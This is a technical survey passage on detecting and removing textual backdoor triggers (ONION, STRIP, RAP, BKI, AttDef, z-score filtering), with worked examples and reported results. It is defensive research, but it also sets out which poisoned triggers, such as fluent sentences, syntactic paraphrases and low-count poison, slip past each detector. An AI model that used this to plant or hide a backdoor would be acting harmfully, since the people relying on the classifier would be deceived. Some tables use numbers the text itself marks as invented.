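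These results partly contradict the reasoning behind DAN. LWP and EP are easiest to see in the early layers, but for triggers planted through poisoned data alone, those layers seem to add mostly noise. A defender who suspects a poisoned dataset can reasonably concentrate on the later layers, as long as they use several and not just the last. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot safely ignore the early layers, because the attacker may have edited the embeddings directly. Such an attacker can also add a penalty during training that pulls triggered representations towards clean ones, as discussed in the section on adaptive triggers.

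## Removing words that make a text less fluent: ONION

ONION needs only the incoming text and a general-purpose language model, so it can also protect a classifier that the user reaches over the internet and cannot inspect. *ONION* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2020) builds on the fact that nearly all text backdoors of the time inserted text unrelated to its surroundings. A language model can easily detect a trigger like "cf" in the middle of an ordinary sentence about a film. ONION deletes such words to remove the trigger, then passes the remaining text to the classifier.

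For each incoming text, it does the following.

1. Compute the text's perplexity, p₀, under GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019.
2. Delete the first word, compute the perplexity p₁ of what remains, and put the word back. Do the same for every other word.
3. Give each word the suspicion score fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ, which is the drop in perplexity when that word is missing.
4. Delete all words that score above a threshold.

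GPT-2 reads from left to right and gives each word a probability based on the words before it. For a text of m words with probabilities P₁ to Pₘ, the perplexity is

(1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/Pₘ)^(1/m).

If every word had a probability of 1/50, the perplexity would be 50.

In the sentence "a funny and mn moving film", the values of 1/P for the six words might be 20, 500, 10, 100,000, 2,000 and 20 (all numbers in this example are illustrative). Their product is 4 × 10¹⁴, and its sixth root, the perplexity, is about 271. Without "mn", the word "moving" comes straight after "and", where it is much less surprising, so its value falls from 2,000 to 50. The value for "film" falls from 20 to 10. The product of the remaining five values is 5 × 10⁷ and the perplexity is about 35, so "mn" scores 236.

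| Deleted word | Perplexity of the rest | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 833 | −562 |
| funny | 693 | −422 |
| and | 525 | −254 |
| **mn** | 35 | 236 |
| moving | 347 | −76 |
| film | 457 | −186 |

The other words have negative scores because deleting them leaves "mn" in place, with fewer ordinary words to bring down the average. Any threshold between −76 and 236 would delete only "mn".

In real sentences, a trigger word can score lower than an ordinary word. Qi and colleagues print a few SST-2 reviews with their word scores, in which the triggers "mn", "tq" and "mb" score 149, 211 and 86.88. But "soccer" scores 86.90 in a clean review about a football film, so any threshold that deletes that "mb" would also delete "soccer".

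The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on a set of clean texts. If the defender has no clean texts, Qi and colleagues suggest a threshold of zero, which deletes every word whose removal makes the text more fluent.

ONION runs the language model n + 1 times on a text of n words, which is 20 passes for an average SST-2 sentence and 233 for an average IMDB review. Chen and colleagues used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, about as many as BERT. Cleaning an SST-2 sentence therefore takes roughly twenty times as much computation as classifying it with BERT. *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports 0.99 seconds per text on SST-2 and 1.98 on IMDB. The time only doubled between the two datasets, probably because the hardware can process many of the shortened copies at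 once.

### The original results

Qi and colleagues tested ONION on BERT and on a BiLSTM, an older network that reads text in both directions. The attacks were BadNet, AddSent and variants of BadNet whose triggers are words of medium or high frequency. Across all models, datasets and attacks, ONION lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 56 percentage points on average and clean accuracy by about one point. The table gives the ASR on BERT after cleaning. Before cleaning, it was 93% for high-frequency triggers on SST-2 and at least 98% everywhere else.

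| Dataset | Trigger words per text | BadNet (rare words) | Medium-frequency words | High-frequency words | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 1 | 40% | 33% | 39% | 76% |
| OLID | 3 | 53% | 23% | 23% | 59% |
| AG News | 5 | 52% | 13% | 13% | 37% |

Common trigger words got past ONION no more often than rare ones, because a common word can also be out of place. On OLID and AG News, rare words worked better, possibly because a single rare word can still activate the backdoor after ONION has deleted the others.

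On SST-2, ONION deleted the BadNet trigger from 690 of 912 reviews (76%), and the ASR on those reviews fell to 18%. Some of that 18% must be ordinary error, since the ASR is about 10% even for unpoisoned models. The trigger remained in the other 222 reviews, and the model gave all of them the target label, however many other words ONION had deleted.

Lowering ONION's threshold from the tuned value to zero reduced the ASR for BadNet on SST-2 from 40% to 16%, but increased the loss of clean accuracy from 0.9 to 1.9 points. The ASR for AddSent didn't change.

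### What deleting ordinary words costs

ONION also deletes harmless words, on average 0.63 from each clean SST-2 review. Most are rare words, because language models assign them low probability wherever they occur. In Qi and colleagues' results, the classifier was right on 90% of the 1,297 reviews that lost no words, but on only about 82% of the 524 that lost at least one. This gap weakens their conclusion that the deletions hardly matter, which they based on accuracy not falling steadily as the number of deleted words rose. Reviews with unusual words may be harder to classify anyway, so the deletions needn't account for the whole gap.

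Other groups found that ONION lowers clean accuracy by more than the one point originally reported. Li, Wu and colleagues measured losses of 2.9 points on SST-2 and 2.6 on AG News. Cui and colleagues saw the accuracy of an unpoisoned BERT on SST-2 drop from 91.1% to 86.8%. Users lose this accuracy on clean text whether or not anyone has attacked the model.

### Which triggers contain a word to delete

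ONION's premise is that the trigger is a single word that doesn't fit. Cui and colleagues measured how much each attack changes the average perplexity of a text, which provides a way to test this premise.

| Trigger | SST-2 | HSOL | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | +413 | +1,374 | +18 |
| AddSent | −142 | −174 | +32 |
| SynBkd | −167 | −103 | +635 |
| StyleBkd | +228 | −266 | −15 |

If a BadNet attacker inserts one word, deleting it restores the original text, so the word's suspicion score is exactly the change in perplexity caused by the insertion. On SST-2 this change averages 413, which gives ONION a large signal for detecting the word, although a few extreme texts may account for much of that average.

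AddSent lowers the perplexity of SST-2 reviews because its trigger sentence, "I watch this 3D movie", consists of words that GPT-2 predicts easily, whereas the reviews are clipped and full of unusual words. Deleting a single word from the trigger can also make the text less fluent. For example, deleting "watch" leaves "I this 3D movie", so "watch" gets a low suspicion score. ONION might delete "3D", since "I watch this movie" reads well, but a classifier may still recognise the trigger from the other four words.

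To fix this, Qi and colleagues tried deleting several words at once. They used a genetic algorithm, which starts from many versions of the text with random words missing, keeps the most fluent ones, combines them and repeats. Against AddSent on BERT, the ASR was 9% on AG News, compared with 37% under ONION, and 16% on OLID, compared with 59%. On SST-2 it was 71%, only slightly below ONION's 76%.

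The perplexity measurements explain the difference between SST-2 and AG News. Removing the whole trigger sentence makes an AG News article more fluent but an SST-2 review less fluent, so a search for more fluent text would not favour removing it on SST-2. The good result on OLID is harder to explain, because AddSent lowers perplexity on HSOL, the other social media dataset. The genetic algorithm also lowered clean accuracy by three to six points in these tests and took much longer to run. Qi and colleagues preferred the simple version.

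Removing almost any single word leaves SynBkd's sentence structure intact. On SST-2 the paraphrases are also more predictable than the original reviews. On AG News they are far less predictable, probably because the paraphrasing model handles long sentences full of names poorly, but they still contain no trigger word for ONION to find.

StyleBkd raises perplexity on SST-2 by more than half as much as BadNet does, but that doesn't make it easy for ONION to stop. ONION compares a text with shortened versions of itself, so it looks for single words that are much odder than the others. If a biblical paraphrase has 20 words, each with a 1/P of 300, its perplexity is 300. If one word is deleted and the rest keep their values, the perplexity is still 300, so every word scores zero. Real paraphrases are less uniform, and ONION may well delete "grievously" or "wherein", but the remaining words are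 still in the style that the classifier has learned to react to.

Zhai, Shen and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in *NCL*. With ONION, the attack success rate on SST-2 fell from 100% to 33% for BadNet but stayed just below 100% for AddSent. It fell only from 97% to 91% for SynBkd and from 90% to 82% for StyleBkd.

### Long documents

BadNet raises perplexity by 413 on SST-2 but by only 18 on AG News, where the texts are twice as long. Perplexity is an average over words, so one word counts for less in a longer text. Suppose, for illustration, every ordinary word has a 1/P of 50 and the trigger has 100,000. In a text of 20 words including the trigger, the perplexity is 50 × 2,000^(1/20), or about 73, and the trigger scores 23. In a text of 233 words, the perplexity is about 51.7, and the same trigger scores less than 2.

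Li, Wu and colleagues found that ONION has almost no effect on texts as long as IMDB reviews. Averaged over four insertion attacks, it reduced the attack success rate by 44.86 percentage points on SST-2 and by 0.14 points on IMDB. They inserted five trigger words into each IMDB review for the three word-based attacks, so ONION may have had to find all five.

Lowering the threshold for long texts helps only up to a point, because the scores of ordinary words shrink too. An IMDB review also has about twelve times as many ordinary words as an SST-2 sentence, and any of them might score higher than the trigger. Li, Wu and colleagues had the opposite problem with ELECTRA, a language model trained to spot words that another model has replaced. They treated a text as suspicious if ELECTRA flagged any word in it. This caught nearly all the triggered IMDB reviews, but also 93% of the clean ones, compared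 with 24% of clean SST-2 sentences.

### Larger language models and whole-text perplexity

Using a newer and larger language model than GPT-2 does not necessarily make triggers easier to find. *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods* (2025) measured perplexity with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3, Qwen2 and Mistral. Under all three, the poisoned texts had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones, and removing the trigger changed their perplexity very little. The attack repeats the user's original instruction later in the text, and a good language model predicts repeated text easily.

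A defender who measures the perplexity of the whole text, without deleting words, doesn't have to assume that the trigger is one word, but still has to assume that poison makes text less fluent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) used GPT-2 to score poisoned datasets for three tasks, and in each the poisoned inputs had a lower median perplexity than the clean ones. On one of them, FalseReject, the medians were 35 for poisoned inputs and 92 for clean ones. Flagging high perplexity gave an AUROC of 8.4% on that dataset, far below chance, and caught none of the poison when it flagged under 5% of clean inputs. Flagging low perplexity instead would have given an AUROC of 91.6%, but a defender would have to know beforehand that the poisoned inputs were more fluent. On SST-2, that rule would rank most BadNet texts as harmless.

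Stronger models seem to help when the trigger is an odd word. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that fill in many missing words at once instead of writing from left to right. Whole-text perplexity under GPT-2 gave AUROCs of 53% to 80%, and ONION gave 61% to 91%. When Wang and colleagues measured how probable each input was under the much larger model they were testing, the AUROCs rose to between 82% and 98%. Size may not be the only reason, since these models can use the words on both sides of a gap and GPT-2 uses only those before it. With 5% of clean inputs flagged, the larger models still missed between 20% and 61% of triggered inputs in one of the paper's two groups of attacks.

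In the same experiments, when the backdoor made the model write malicious code, the trigger had the highest score of any word in its text 84% of the time. Yet ONION flagged only 29% of the triggered texts at the 5% setting, because clean texts also contain words with high scores. The "soccer" problem is therefore common, and it accounts for more of the misses here than failure to pick out the right word.

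When triggers are chosen to sound natural, even ONION's ranking of words within a text fails. In *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), which concerns language models that carry out tasks, the trigger word ranked about 21st on average by suspicion score, so ONION would usually have to delete many innocent words before reaching it. *TrapVLA* (2026) tests ONION at different thresholds against its own attacks, which hide fluent triggers in written instructions for robots. At a threshold of zero, ONION deleted part of the trigger in 2.7% of the triggered instructions. At −5 it did so in 56.8%, but it also altered 94.6% of the clean instructions. It never removed a whole trigger at any threshold.

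## Testing whether a prediction survives perturbation: STRIP and RAP

A fluent trigger can get past ONION, but it still has to override everything else in the text. If the target label is "positive", a backdoored model should classify a review with the trigger as positive however many complaints the review contains. Perturbation defences therefore change the text and treat it as suspicious if the prediction changes too little.

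In *RAP*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021) planted the BadNet trigger "cf" in a BERT classifier of Amazon reviews, then inserted "cf" into 200-word strings of random words. The model classified 99.6% of these strings as positive, which shows how little the rest of the text can matter. They compare backdoor training to adversarial training, in which developers disturb each training example slightly so that the model learns to ignore the disturbance. A backdoor attacker instead pairs one trigger with many whole texts from the opposite class, so the model learns to ignore the texts and follow the trigger.

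### STRIP and the entropy of altered copies

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) first used the test on images, superimposing other pictures on each incoming one. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to text by replacing words. For each incoming text, the detector does the following.

1. Make N copies of the text.
2. For each copy, draw another text at random from a held-out set and rank its words by TF-IDF. This score is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare in others.
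3. Overwrite a random 70% of the words in the copy with the highest-ranked words from the other text.
4. Run the classifier on every copy and compute the entropy of each prediction, which measures how unsure the classifier is.
5. Average the entropies and flag the text if the average is below a threshold.

If yₙᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to label i for copy n, the score is

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ.

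With two labels, a perturbed copy contributes an entropy of 1 if the classifier is split evenly and 0 if it is certain. To set the threshold, the defender computes H for a set of clean texts and sorts the results. For a false rejection rate (FRR) of 1% with 2,000 clean texts, the threshold is the 20th-lowest value. The defender needs the classifier's output probabilities, but doesn't need access to its internals or to know the target label.

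The table gives invented results for five copies of each of four reviews. The threshold is 0.29, about what Gao, Kim and colleagues used for IMDB at an FRR of 3%.

| Incoming review | Probability of "positive" for each copy | H | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.81 | No |
| Triggered, trigger survives in every copy | 0.99, 0.98, 0.99, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.12 | Yes |
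| Triggered, trigger lost from three copies | 0.99, 0.98, 0.60, 0.30, 0.50 | 0.61 | No |
| Clean, but the classifier is always confident | 0.98, 0.01, 0.99, 0.02, 0.99 | 0.11 | Yes |

STRIP gets the last two reviews wrong. In the always-confident case, the label changes in two of the five copies, so the prediction did not survive perturbation. The formula does not detect this because it averages the entropies of single predictions and never compares one copy with another. It therefore measures stability only indirectly, by assuming that the classifier will be unsure about scrambled clean text. Taking the entropy of the averaged predictions instead would give the always-confident review 0.97 and the successfully detected one 0.12.

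Gao, Kim and colleagues planted ten triggers, one for each label, in a classifier of consumer complaints, and found a few clean complaints with entropy as low as that of triggered ones. Keeping the FRR at 1% or below required a threshold lower than the entropy of nearly all these clean complaints, and for some triggers the detector then missed many texts. At an FRR of 5%, it missed fewer than 3% of the triggered texts for every trigger.

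The main text experiments used an LSTM on IMDB, and both an LSTM and a convolutional network on the ten-category consumer complaints. The attacker inserted seven trigger words into each 100-word review and ten into each 150-word complaint. The detector made 100 copies of each text.

| Data and model | Source of replacement words | FAR at 3% FRR | FAR at 1% FRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, LSTM | Any review | 10.3% | 24.0% |
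| IMDB, LSTM | Reviews with the opposite label | 2.05% | 7.1% |
| Complaints, LSTM | Any complaint | 3.5% | 19.6% |
| Complaints, convolutional network | Any complaint | 0.15% | 6.1% |

For the second row, the detector first classified the incoming review and then took replacement words only from reviews with the other label. Because these words contradict the prediction, they test it harder than random words would. The paper's abstract gives an average FAR of 1.1% for text, which seems to leave out the complaints LSTM. With that model included, the average at 3% FRR is 1.9%, counting only the better of the two IMDB results.

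### When the replacement removes the trigger

Using seven or ten trigger words per text makes a backdoor easy for STRIP to detect. If the detector overwrites 70 of a review's 100 words, at least one of seven trigger words survives in about twelve copies out of thirteen. A single trigger word survives in only three copies out of ten, and the other seven copies behave like copies of a clean text. In Gao, Kim and colleagues' own tests of triggers from one to fifteen words long, the FAR generally fell as the trigger got longer. Some of the misses for the one-word trigger were harmless, because that attack succeeded only 70% of the time.

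Replacing fewer words makes the trigger more likely to survive, but it also leaves more of a clean text intact, so clean predictions become stable too. Yang and colleagues tried replacing between 5% and 90% of the words and found no share that worked in every case. Against BadNet, the best share was 5% on Amazon reviews, 40% on IMDB and 70% on Jigsaw, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. They reported STRIP's results using the best share for each attack and dataset, which a defender who doesn't know the attack could not have chosen.

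A trigger sentence is even more fragile, because replacing a few of its words can disable it. The AddSent trigger that Yang and colleagues used on IMDB has 14 words. If the detector replaces 5% of the text, the sentence has about an even chance of staying intact, but at 40% the chance is below one in a thousand. That probably explains why replacing 5% worked best against AddSent on four of their five datasets.

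*Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by choosing which words to replace. Its detector keeps punctuation, rare words, and function words such as "when" and "if", since insertion triggers are often rare words and syntactic triggers depend on function words. It replaces the remaining words with words of the same part of speech that the classifier associates with a different label. In one example, "his story is in pain" becomes "his rumor sucks in pain", but the backdoored model still classifies the sentence as positive because it begins with "when" and keeps its structure. The detector flags a text if the label stays the same, with a probability above 90%, in more than eight of ten attempts. Because it compares labels directly, a confident change of label counts as a change.

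On BERT, this method caught every BadNet and AddSent text on SST-2, AG News and the 14-topic DBpedia. Against SynBkd on SST-2, it missed 0.6% to 5.7% of triggered texts across five sentence templates. But the precision figures in the paper imply that it also flagged 7% to 14% of clean texts, more than the 1% to 5% that most detectors are allowed. The method would also struggle with a trigger made of common nouns or adjectives, because it would replace those words.

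Other detectors use variations of the same test. BBCaL, from 2024, checks whether the prediction stays consistent as the text is progressively altered, according to *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026). For chat models, *Probe before You Talk* (2025) adapts STRIP by adding an unrelated question about flying a kite to the user's prompt. The score is the change in the model's probabilities for the first word of its answer. Like RAP, this method adds text instead of replacing it, which leaves the trigger whole.

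### RAP and the specially tuned word

Like DAN, RAP (robustness-aware perturbation) is for users who have downloaded a classifier and have a small clean validation set. The defender picks one label to protect, such as "positive", and one rare word as the perturbation. The defender then trains that word's embedding until adding the word to the start of a clean positive review moderately lowers the probability of "positive". Because only this embedding changes, predictions for texts without the word stay the same.

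Let p(x) be the probability of the protected label for a clean text x, and let p(r + x) be the probability after the defender adds the tuned word r. The drop is

d(x) = p(x) − p(r + x).

Training minimises the average, over clean texts with the protected label, of

λ · max(0, c_low − d(x)) + max(0, d(x) − c_up).

The first term penalises drops below c_low, and the second penalises drops above c_up, because a word strong enough to overwhelm any text would also lower the probability for triggered texts. Yang and colleagues set c_low to 0.1 and c_up to 0.3. The weight λ is normally 1. Three invented reviews show how the terms work early in training.

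| Clean positive review | p(x) | p(r + x) | Drop | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.18 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The average loss is 0.07. Further training would try to strengthen the word's effect on A and weaken it on C.

After training, the defender measures the drop for every clean validation text with the protected label. For an FRR of 1%, the threshold is the 1st percentile of these drops. If the threshold is negative, the defender increases λ and trains again. When the model gives a new text the protected label, the detector adds the tuned word, runs the model again, and flags the text if the drop is below the threshold.

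Suppose the threshold is 0.08. A clean review that goes from 0.96 to 0.78 drops by 0.18 and passes. A triggered review that goes from 0.99 to 0.98 drops by only 0.01, so the detector flags it.

Yang and colleagues tune an embedding because they found it very hard, and sometimes impossible, to find an existing word that lowers the probability of every clean text by a controlled amount. They also derive a condition under which a suitable perturbation exists in a classifier with two labels. Let δ be the drop it must cause in every clean text with the protected label, and let σ(δ) be the size of the smallest change to the input that achieves this. Their proof says that the same change lowers the probability for a triggered text by at most 2aσ(δ)/b. Here a is the highest probability that any triggered text reaches, minus one quarter, and b reflects how far a text with the other label can move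 before its label might change. The perturbation can separate the two groups if

2aσ(δ)/b < δ.

This makes RAP plausible but doesn't guarantee that it will work on a particular model. Yang and colleagues don't measure a, b or σ(δ). They argue that σ(δ) should be tiny because earlier researchers had found short strings of meaningless words that changed a classifier's prediction for almost any text.

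### The original comparison

Yang and colleagues tested RAP and STRIP on BERT with five datasets: three of reviews (IMDB, Yelp and Amazon) and two of toxic language (Twitter and Jigsaw). They inserted only one trigger word or sentence into each text. The table gives FARs at an FRR of 1% on the validation texts. STRIP used 20 copies of each text.

| Dataset | BadNet, STRIP | BadNet, RAP | AddSent, STRIP | AddSent, RAP |
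|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.88% | 0.20% | 27.78% | 1.35% |
| Yelp | 31.38% | 0.00% | 31.02% | 0.07% |
| Amazon | 5.08% | 0.01% | 1.37% | 0.00% |
| Twitter | 10.75% | 0.00% | 29.85% | 0.03% |
| Jigsaw | 72.84% | 0.00% | 82.81% | 0.08% |

RAP's worst result was a FAR of 9.67% on Jigsaw against EP, the attack that changes only the trigger word's embedding. STRIP missed 68.82% of the same texts. Both methods' scores vary much more in later benchmarks (see the comparison of detectors below).

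Neither original paper tests triggers that rewrite the text. STRIP's random replacements should damage a trigger such as a sentence structure or a biblical style, while RAP leaves the wording unchanged. Yang and colleagues argue that their analysis extends to triggers that vary from text to text, but whether a style keeps a model's prediction as stable as "cf" does has to be tested.

In *BDMMT*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2023) perturb the model instead of the text. The defender plants their own backdoor in the suspect model, makes many randomly altered versions of that backdoored model, and records how much each text's prediction changes between versions. A detector trained on clean texts and the defender's own triggered texts then flags incoming texts whose predictions show the same unusual stability. It caught about 70% of style-triggered texts on SST-2 and 76% on AG News, compared with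 at least 89% for character, word and sentence triggers on IMDB, Yelp and AG News. These results suggest that predictions for style-triggered texts are also unusually stable, but less reliably so.

### Which label to protect

RAP's training objective includes the probability of one particular label, so the defender has to decide beforehand which label an attacker would want. This is easy for a spam filter, but on AG News an attacker has no clear reason to prefer "sports" to "business", and a word tuned to protect "sports" does not help detect articles that a trigger causes the model to label "business".

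Yang and colleagues suggest treating each label as the protected one in turn. This requires four tuned words and four thresholds for AG News, and fourteen of each for DBpedia. An incoming text would still need only two passes, because the detector can use the word for the predicted label. But dividing the validation texts among the labels leaves fewer for tuning each word and makes a 1st-percentile threshold less reliable. If a label has 100 clean texts, only one falls below the threshold. False alarms can also occur under every label, because the detector now tests every clean text instead of only those the model assigns to a single protected label.

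Li, Wu and colleagues treat RAP as a method for two labels only and did not run it on AG News, which has four. They wanted to correct predictions as well as detect triggers, so they switched the label of each flagged text. With two labels there is only one alternative, but with four, detecting a trigger does not reveal which of the other three is right. RAP can still detect triggers in such a task if the defender is willing to reject flagged texts without correcting their labels.

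The size of the validation set also seems to matter for two-label tasks. In Li, Wu and colleagues' tests, RAP lowered the attack success rate by 98 percentage points on IMDB (8,300 validation texts), 84 on OLID (1,300) and 56 on SST-2 (873). They suggest that more clean text helps to tune the word, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

### Costs and weak backdoors

STRIP runs the classifier N + 1 times for each text, or 21 times with 20 perturbed copies. RAP runs it twice, or once if the text doesn't receive the protected label. ONION needs more than 200 passes through GPT-2 for an average IMDB review.

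STRIP adds less delay than its number of passes suggests, because hardware can process the copies together. With 20 copies, Gao, Kim and colleagues measured an increase from 12 to 49 milliseconds per text for the IMDB LSTM and from 84 to 118 for the complaints LSTM. RAP is faster once it is running, but the defender must first tune the word and must be able to edit the model's embeddings. STRIP can protect a classifier that the user reaches over the internet, if the classifier returns probabilities.

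Both methods depend on the backdoor being strong. Gao, Kim and colleagues regard this as an advantage, since an attacker who weakens the backdoor to avoid detection also gives up some successful attacks. But a backdoor can be weak enough to escape RAP and still work. If the tuned word lowers a triggered review's score from 0.93 to 0.79, the drop of 0.14 exceeds the example threshold of 0.08, so the review passes and the model still classifies it as positive.

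Fine-tuning the downloaded model on clean data can weaken a backdoor in this way. When Yang and colleagues tested this case, they lowered the bounds on the drop from 0.1 and 0.3 to 0.05 and 0.2, and RAP missed at most 8.9% of triggered texts at an FRR of 1%. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that RAP often failed after fine-tuning on SST-2. Their explanation is that the trigger no longer kept the probability stable enough, so the tuned word lowered it almost as much for triggered texts as for clean ones.

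## Finding words that decide the prediction or track the label

STRIP and RAP can flag a text, but they don't show which of its words form the trigger. The defences in this section look for those words, as ONION does, but without relying on fluency. Some measure how much each word changes the classifier's output, which requires a trained model but works on a single text. Others measure how much more often a word occurs with one label than with the others, which requires a labelled dataset but not necessarily a model. With either approach, a common word like "watched" can look as suspicious as a rare token like "mn".

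### BKI and changes in the hidden state

Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, designed a training-time filter, BKI, against their own earlier attack, AddSent. An LSTM reads one word at a time and updates a vector called the hidden state after each. The classifier picks the label from the last hidden state. BKI gives each word i in a training text the score

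f = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞ + ‖h − h′ᵢ‖∞,

where hᵢ is the hidden state after word i, h is the last hidden state, and h′ᵢ is the last hidden state when the model reads the text without word i. The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest absolute value in a vector. The first term measures how much the word changes the hidden state when the LSTM reads it, and the second measures how much difference the word still makes at the end of the text.

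BKI keeps the five highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords and pools them across the dataset. For every combination of keyword and label, it records the number of texts, N, and the average score, and then ranks the combinations by

g = average f × log₁₀ N × log₁₀(s/N).

Chen and Dai set s to the square of one tenth of the dataset's size, so the product of the two logarithms is highest for a keyword that comes from a tenth of the texts. This lowers the rank of words that score highly in only a few texts. The table gives invented scores for 25,000 reviews, 500 of which contain the trigger "time flies like an arrow".

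| Keyword | Texts | Average f | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| flies | 500 | 1.2 | 13.3 |
| bad | 2,500 | 0.6 | 6.9 |
| A rare surname | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

BKI deletes every text that has the top-ranked word among its five keywords, and the defender then retrains the model. One word is enough to remove a trigger that is a whole sentence. Chen and Dai found that "flies" and "arrow" both scored highly in the poisoned texts, so the defender could use either word to find nearly all of them.

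The BKI experiments used six trigger sentences on each of four datasets. BKI deleted between 92% and 100% of the poisoned texts, and at least 90% of the texts it deleted were poisoned. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 92% to at most 15%. The highest remaining rates were on IMDB, where the model misclassified about 13% of clean reviews anyway.

BKI assumes there is only one backdoor. If an attacker puts "cf" in some texts and "mn" in others, deleting the texts with "cf" leaves those with "mn" in place. The defender could run BKI again, but some word always ranks first, so the ranking doesn't show when to stop. On clean datasets, BKI deleted between 0.9% and 6.9% of the texts. It deleted the largest share from DBpedia, about 970 texts, which is nearly as many as each of the dataset's fourteen labels has. Accuracy there fell by only one percentage point after retraining.

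### AttDef and attribution

BERT processes all the words of a text together, so it has no hidden state for each step of reading. AttDef, the defence that Li, Wu and colleagues compared with ONION, instead uses attribution, which divides the score of the predicted label among the input words. It passes the score backwards through the network layer by layer, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that contributed to it, until each word has a share. If "mn" makes the model classify a negative review as positive, "mn" should get a large share.

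AttDef processes each incoming text as follows.

1. ELECTRA checks whether any word looks like a replacement. If none does, the classifier's prediction stands.
2. Otherwise, AttDef computes the attribution of every word.
3. It replaces each word above a threshold with BERT's placeholder for a hidden word, and runs the classifier again.

The defender chooses the lowest threshold that reduces accuracy on clean validation texts by no more than 2%. The defence uses ELECTRA only to select which texts to check, based on whether their words fit the context.

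A defender who also has the training data can run the same steps on it. AttDef then lists the words that often have high attribution in texts with one particular label, and masks these words in incoming texts too. Averaged over four datasets and four insertion attacks, this increased the reduction in ASR from 48 to 80 percentage points. It also raised the loss of clean accuracy from 1.7 to 2.9 points, probably because only about one in six listed words belonged to a trigger.

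Attribution works less well when several triggers contribute to the prediction. With three trigger words in each OLID tweet, AttDef without the list reduced the ASR by 24 points, compared with 64 for ONION. With one trigger word, AttDef reduced it by 61 points and ONION by 69. AttDef also had almost no effect on an attack that replaces words with synonyms, lowering its ASR of 92% by less than three points. Synonyms fit their context, so ELECTRA is unlikely to flag them.

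### The z-score and words that track a label

He and colleagues find triggers by counting words and labels, without training a model first. For each word and label, their filter computes

z = (p̂ − p) / √(p(1 − p)/n),

where n is the number of training examples that contain the word, p̂ is the share of those examples with the label, and p is the label's share of the whole dataset. If the word had nothing to do with the label, p̂ would vary around p with a standard deviation equal to the denominator. The z-score is therefore the number of standard deviations between the observed share and the expected one.

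Suppose a rare word occurs in 200 reviews, 198 of them negative, and half of all reviews are negative. Then p̂ is 0.99, the denominator is √(0.25/200) = 0.0354, and z is 0.49/0.0354 = 13.9. A score this large would almost never occur by chance. But it doesn't prove that the word is a trigger, as the other invented counts in the table show.

| Word | Reviews | Share negative | z |
|---|---|---|---|
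| mn | 200 | 99% | 13.9 |
| dull | 200 | 90% | 11.3 |
| bad | 2,000 | 80% | 26.8 |
| film | 5,000 | 51% | 1.4 |
| mn, with much more poison | 6,000 | 99% | 75.9 |

"Bad" predicts the label less reliably than "mn" in the first row, but its z-score is higher because z grows with the square root of n. To avoid deleting reviews with ordinary sentiment words, He and colleagues flag only words whose z-scores are at least 18 standard deviations from the mean for all words. They then delete the training examples in which a flagged word occurs with the suspicious label.

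This cut-off should correspond to a z-score of 18 or more. The z-scores of all words would have a standard deviation of about 1 if words had nothing to do with labels, but real words do predict labels, which spreads the scores out further. With two equally common labels, the z-score of a word that occurs in n examples cannot exceed √n, so a word must occur in at least 324 examples to reach 18. The trigger with 200 examples would escape detection, as would one with 250, the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for much larger models. A rarer target label makes detection easier. With four equally common labels, a trigger that has the target label in 198 of its 200 examples would have a z-score of 24.2.

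He and colleagues' attacks leave much more evidence. SST-2 contains about 13,500 poisoned examples at their usual poison rate of 20%, and about 670 even at their lowest rate of 1%. At 20%, the word filter caught all the BadNet poison on SST-2 and deleted almost no clean examples, so sentiment words like "bad" must have been below the cut-off. It also caught all the AddSent poison, but deleted a quarter of the clean examples. The trigger was "I watched this movie", and clean film reviews often contain "this" and "movie" too. On OLID, where the trigger was "no cross, no crown", the filter deleted only 4% of the clean examples.

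### Why word counts expose SynBkd

SynBkd paraphrases sentences to fit a template that begins with a subordinate clause, and English has few common words that can introduce one. In He and colleagues' examples, "it's a charming and often affecting journey" becomes "when he's charming, he's charming", and another paraphrase starts with "if". Each paraphrase looks harmless on its own, but across thousands of them "when" and "if" become strongly associated with the target label, even though the attack doesn't insert a fixed word.

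Suppose "when" occurs in 500 clean reviews, half of them negative, and in 4,000 poisoned reviews, all labelled negative. Then 94% of the reviews with "when" are negative, which gives a z-score of about 60 against a base rate of 50%. On SST-2 at a 20% poison rate, the word filter missed only 1.2% of the SynBkd poison but deleted 26.5% of the clean examples. At a 1% poison rate, it missed 17.1% of the poison.

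Counting pairs of adjacent words instead of single words makes the filter much worse. He et al. filtered SST-2 with each version, retrained BERT on the filtered data, and measured the attack success rate.

| Counted feature | BadNet | AddSent | SynBkd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9.4% | 3.0% | 37.3% |
| Pairs of words | 100.0% | 3.5% | 94.8% |

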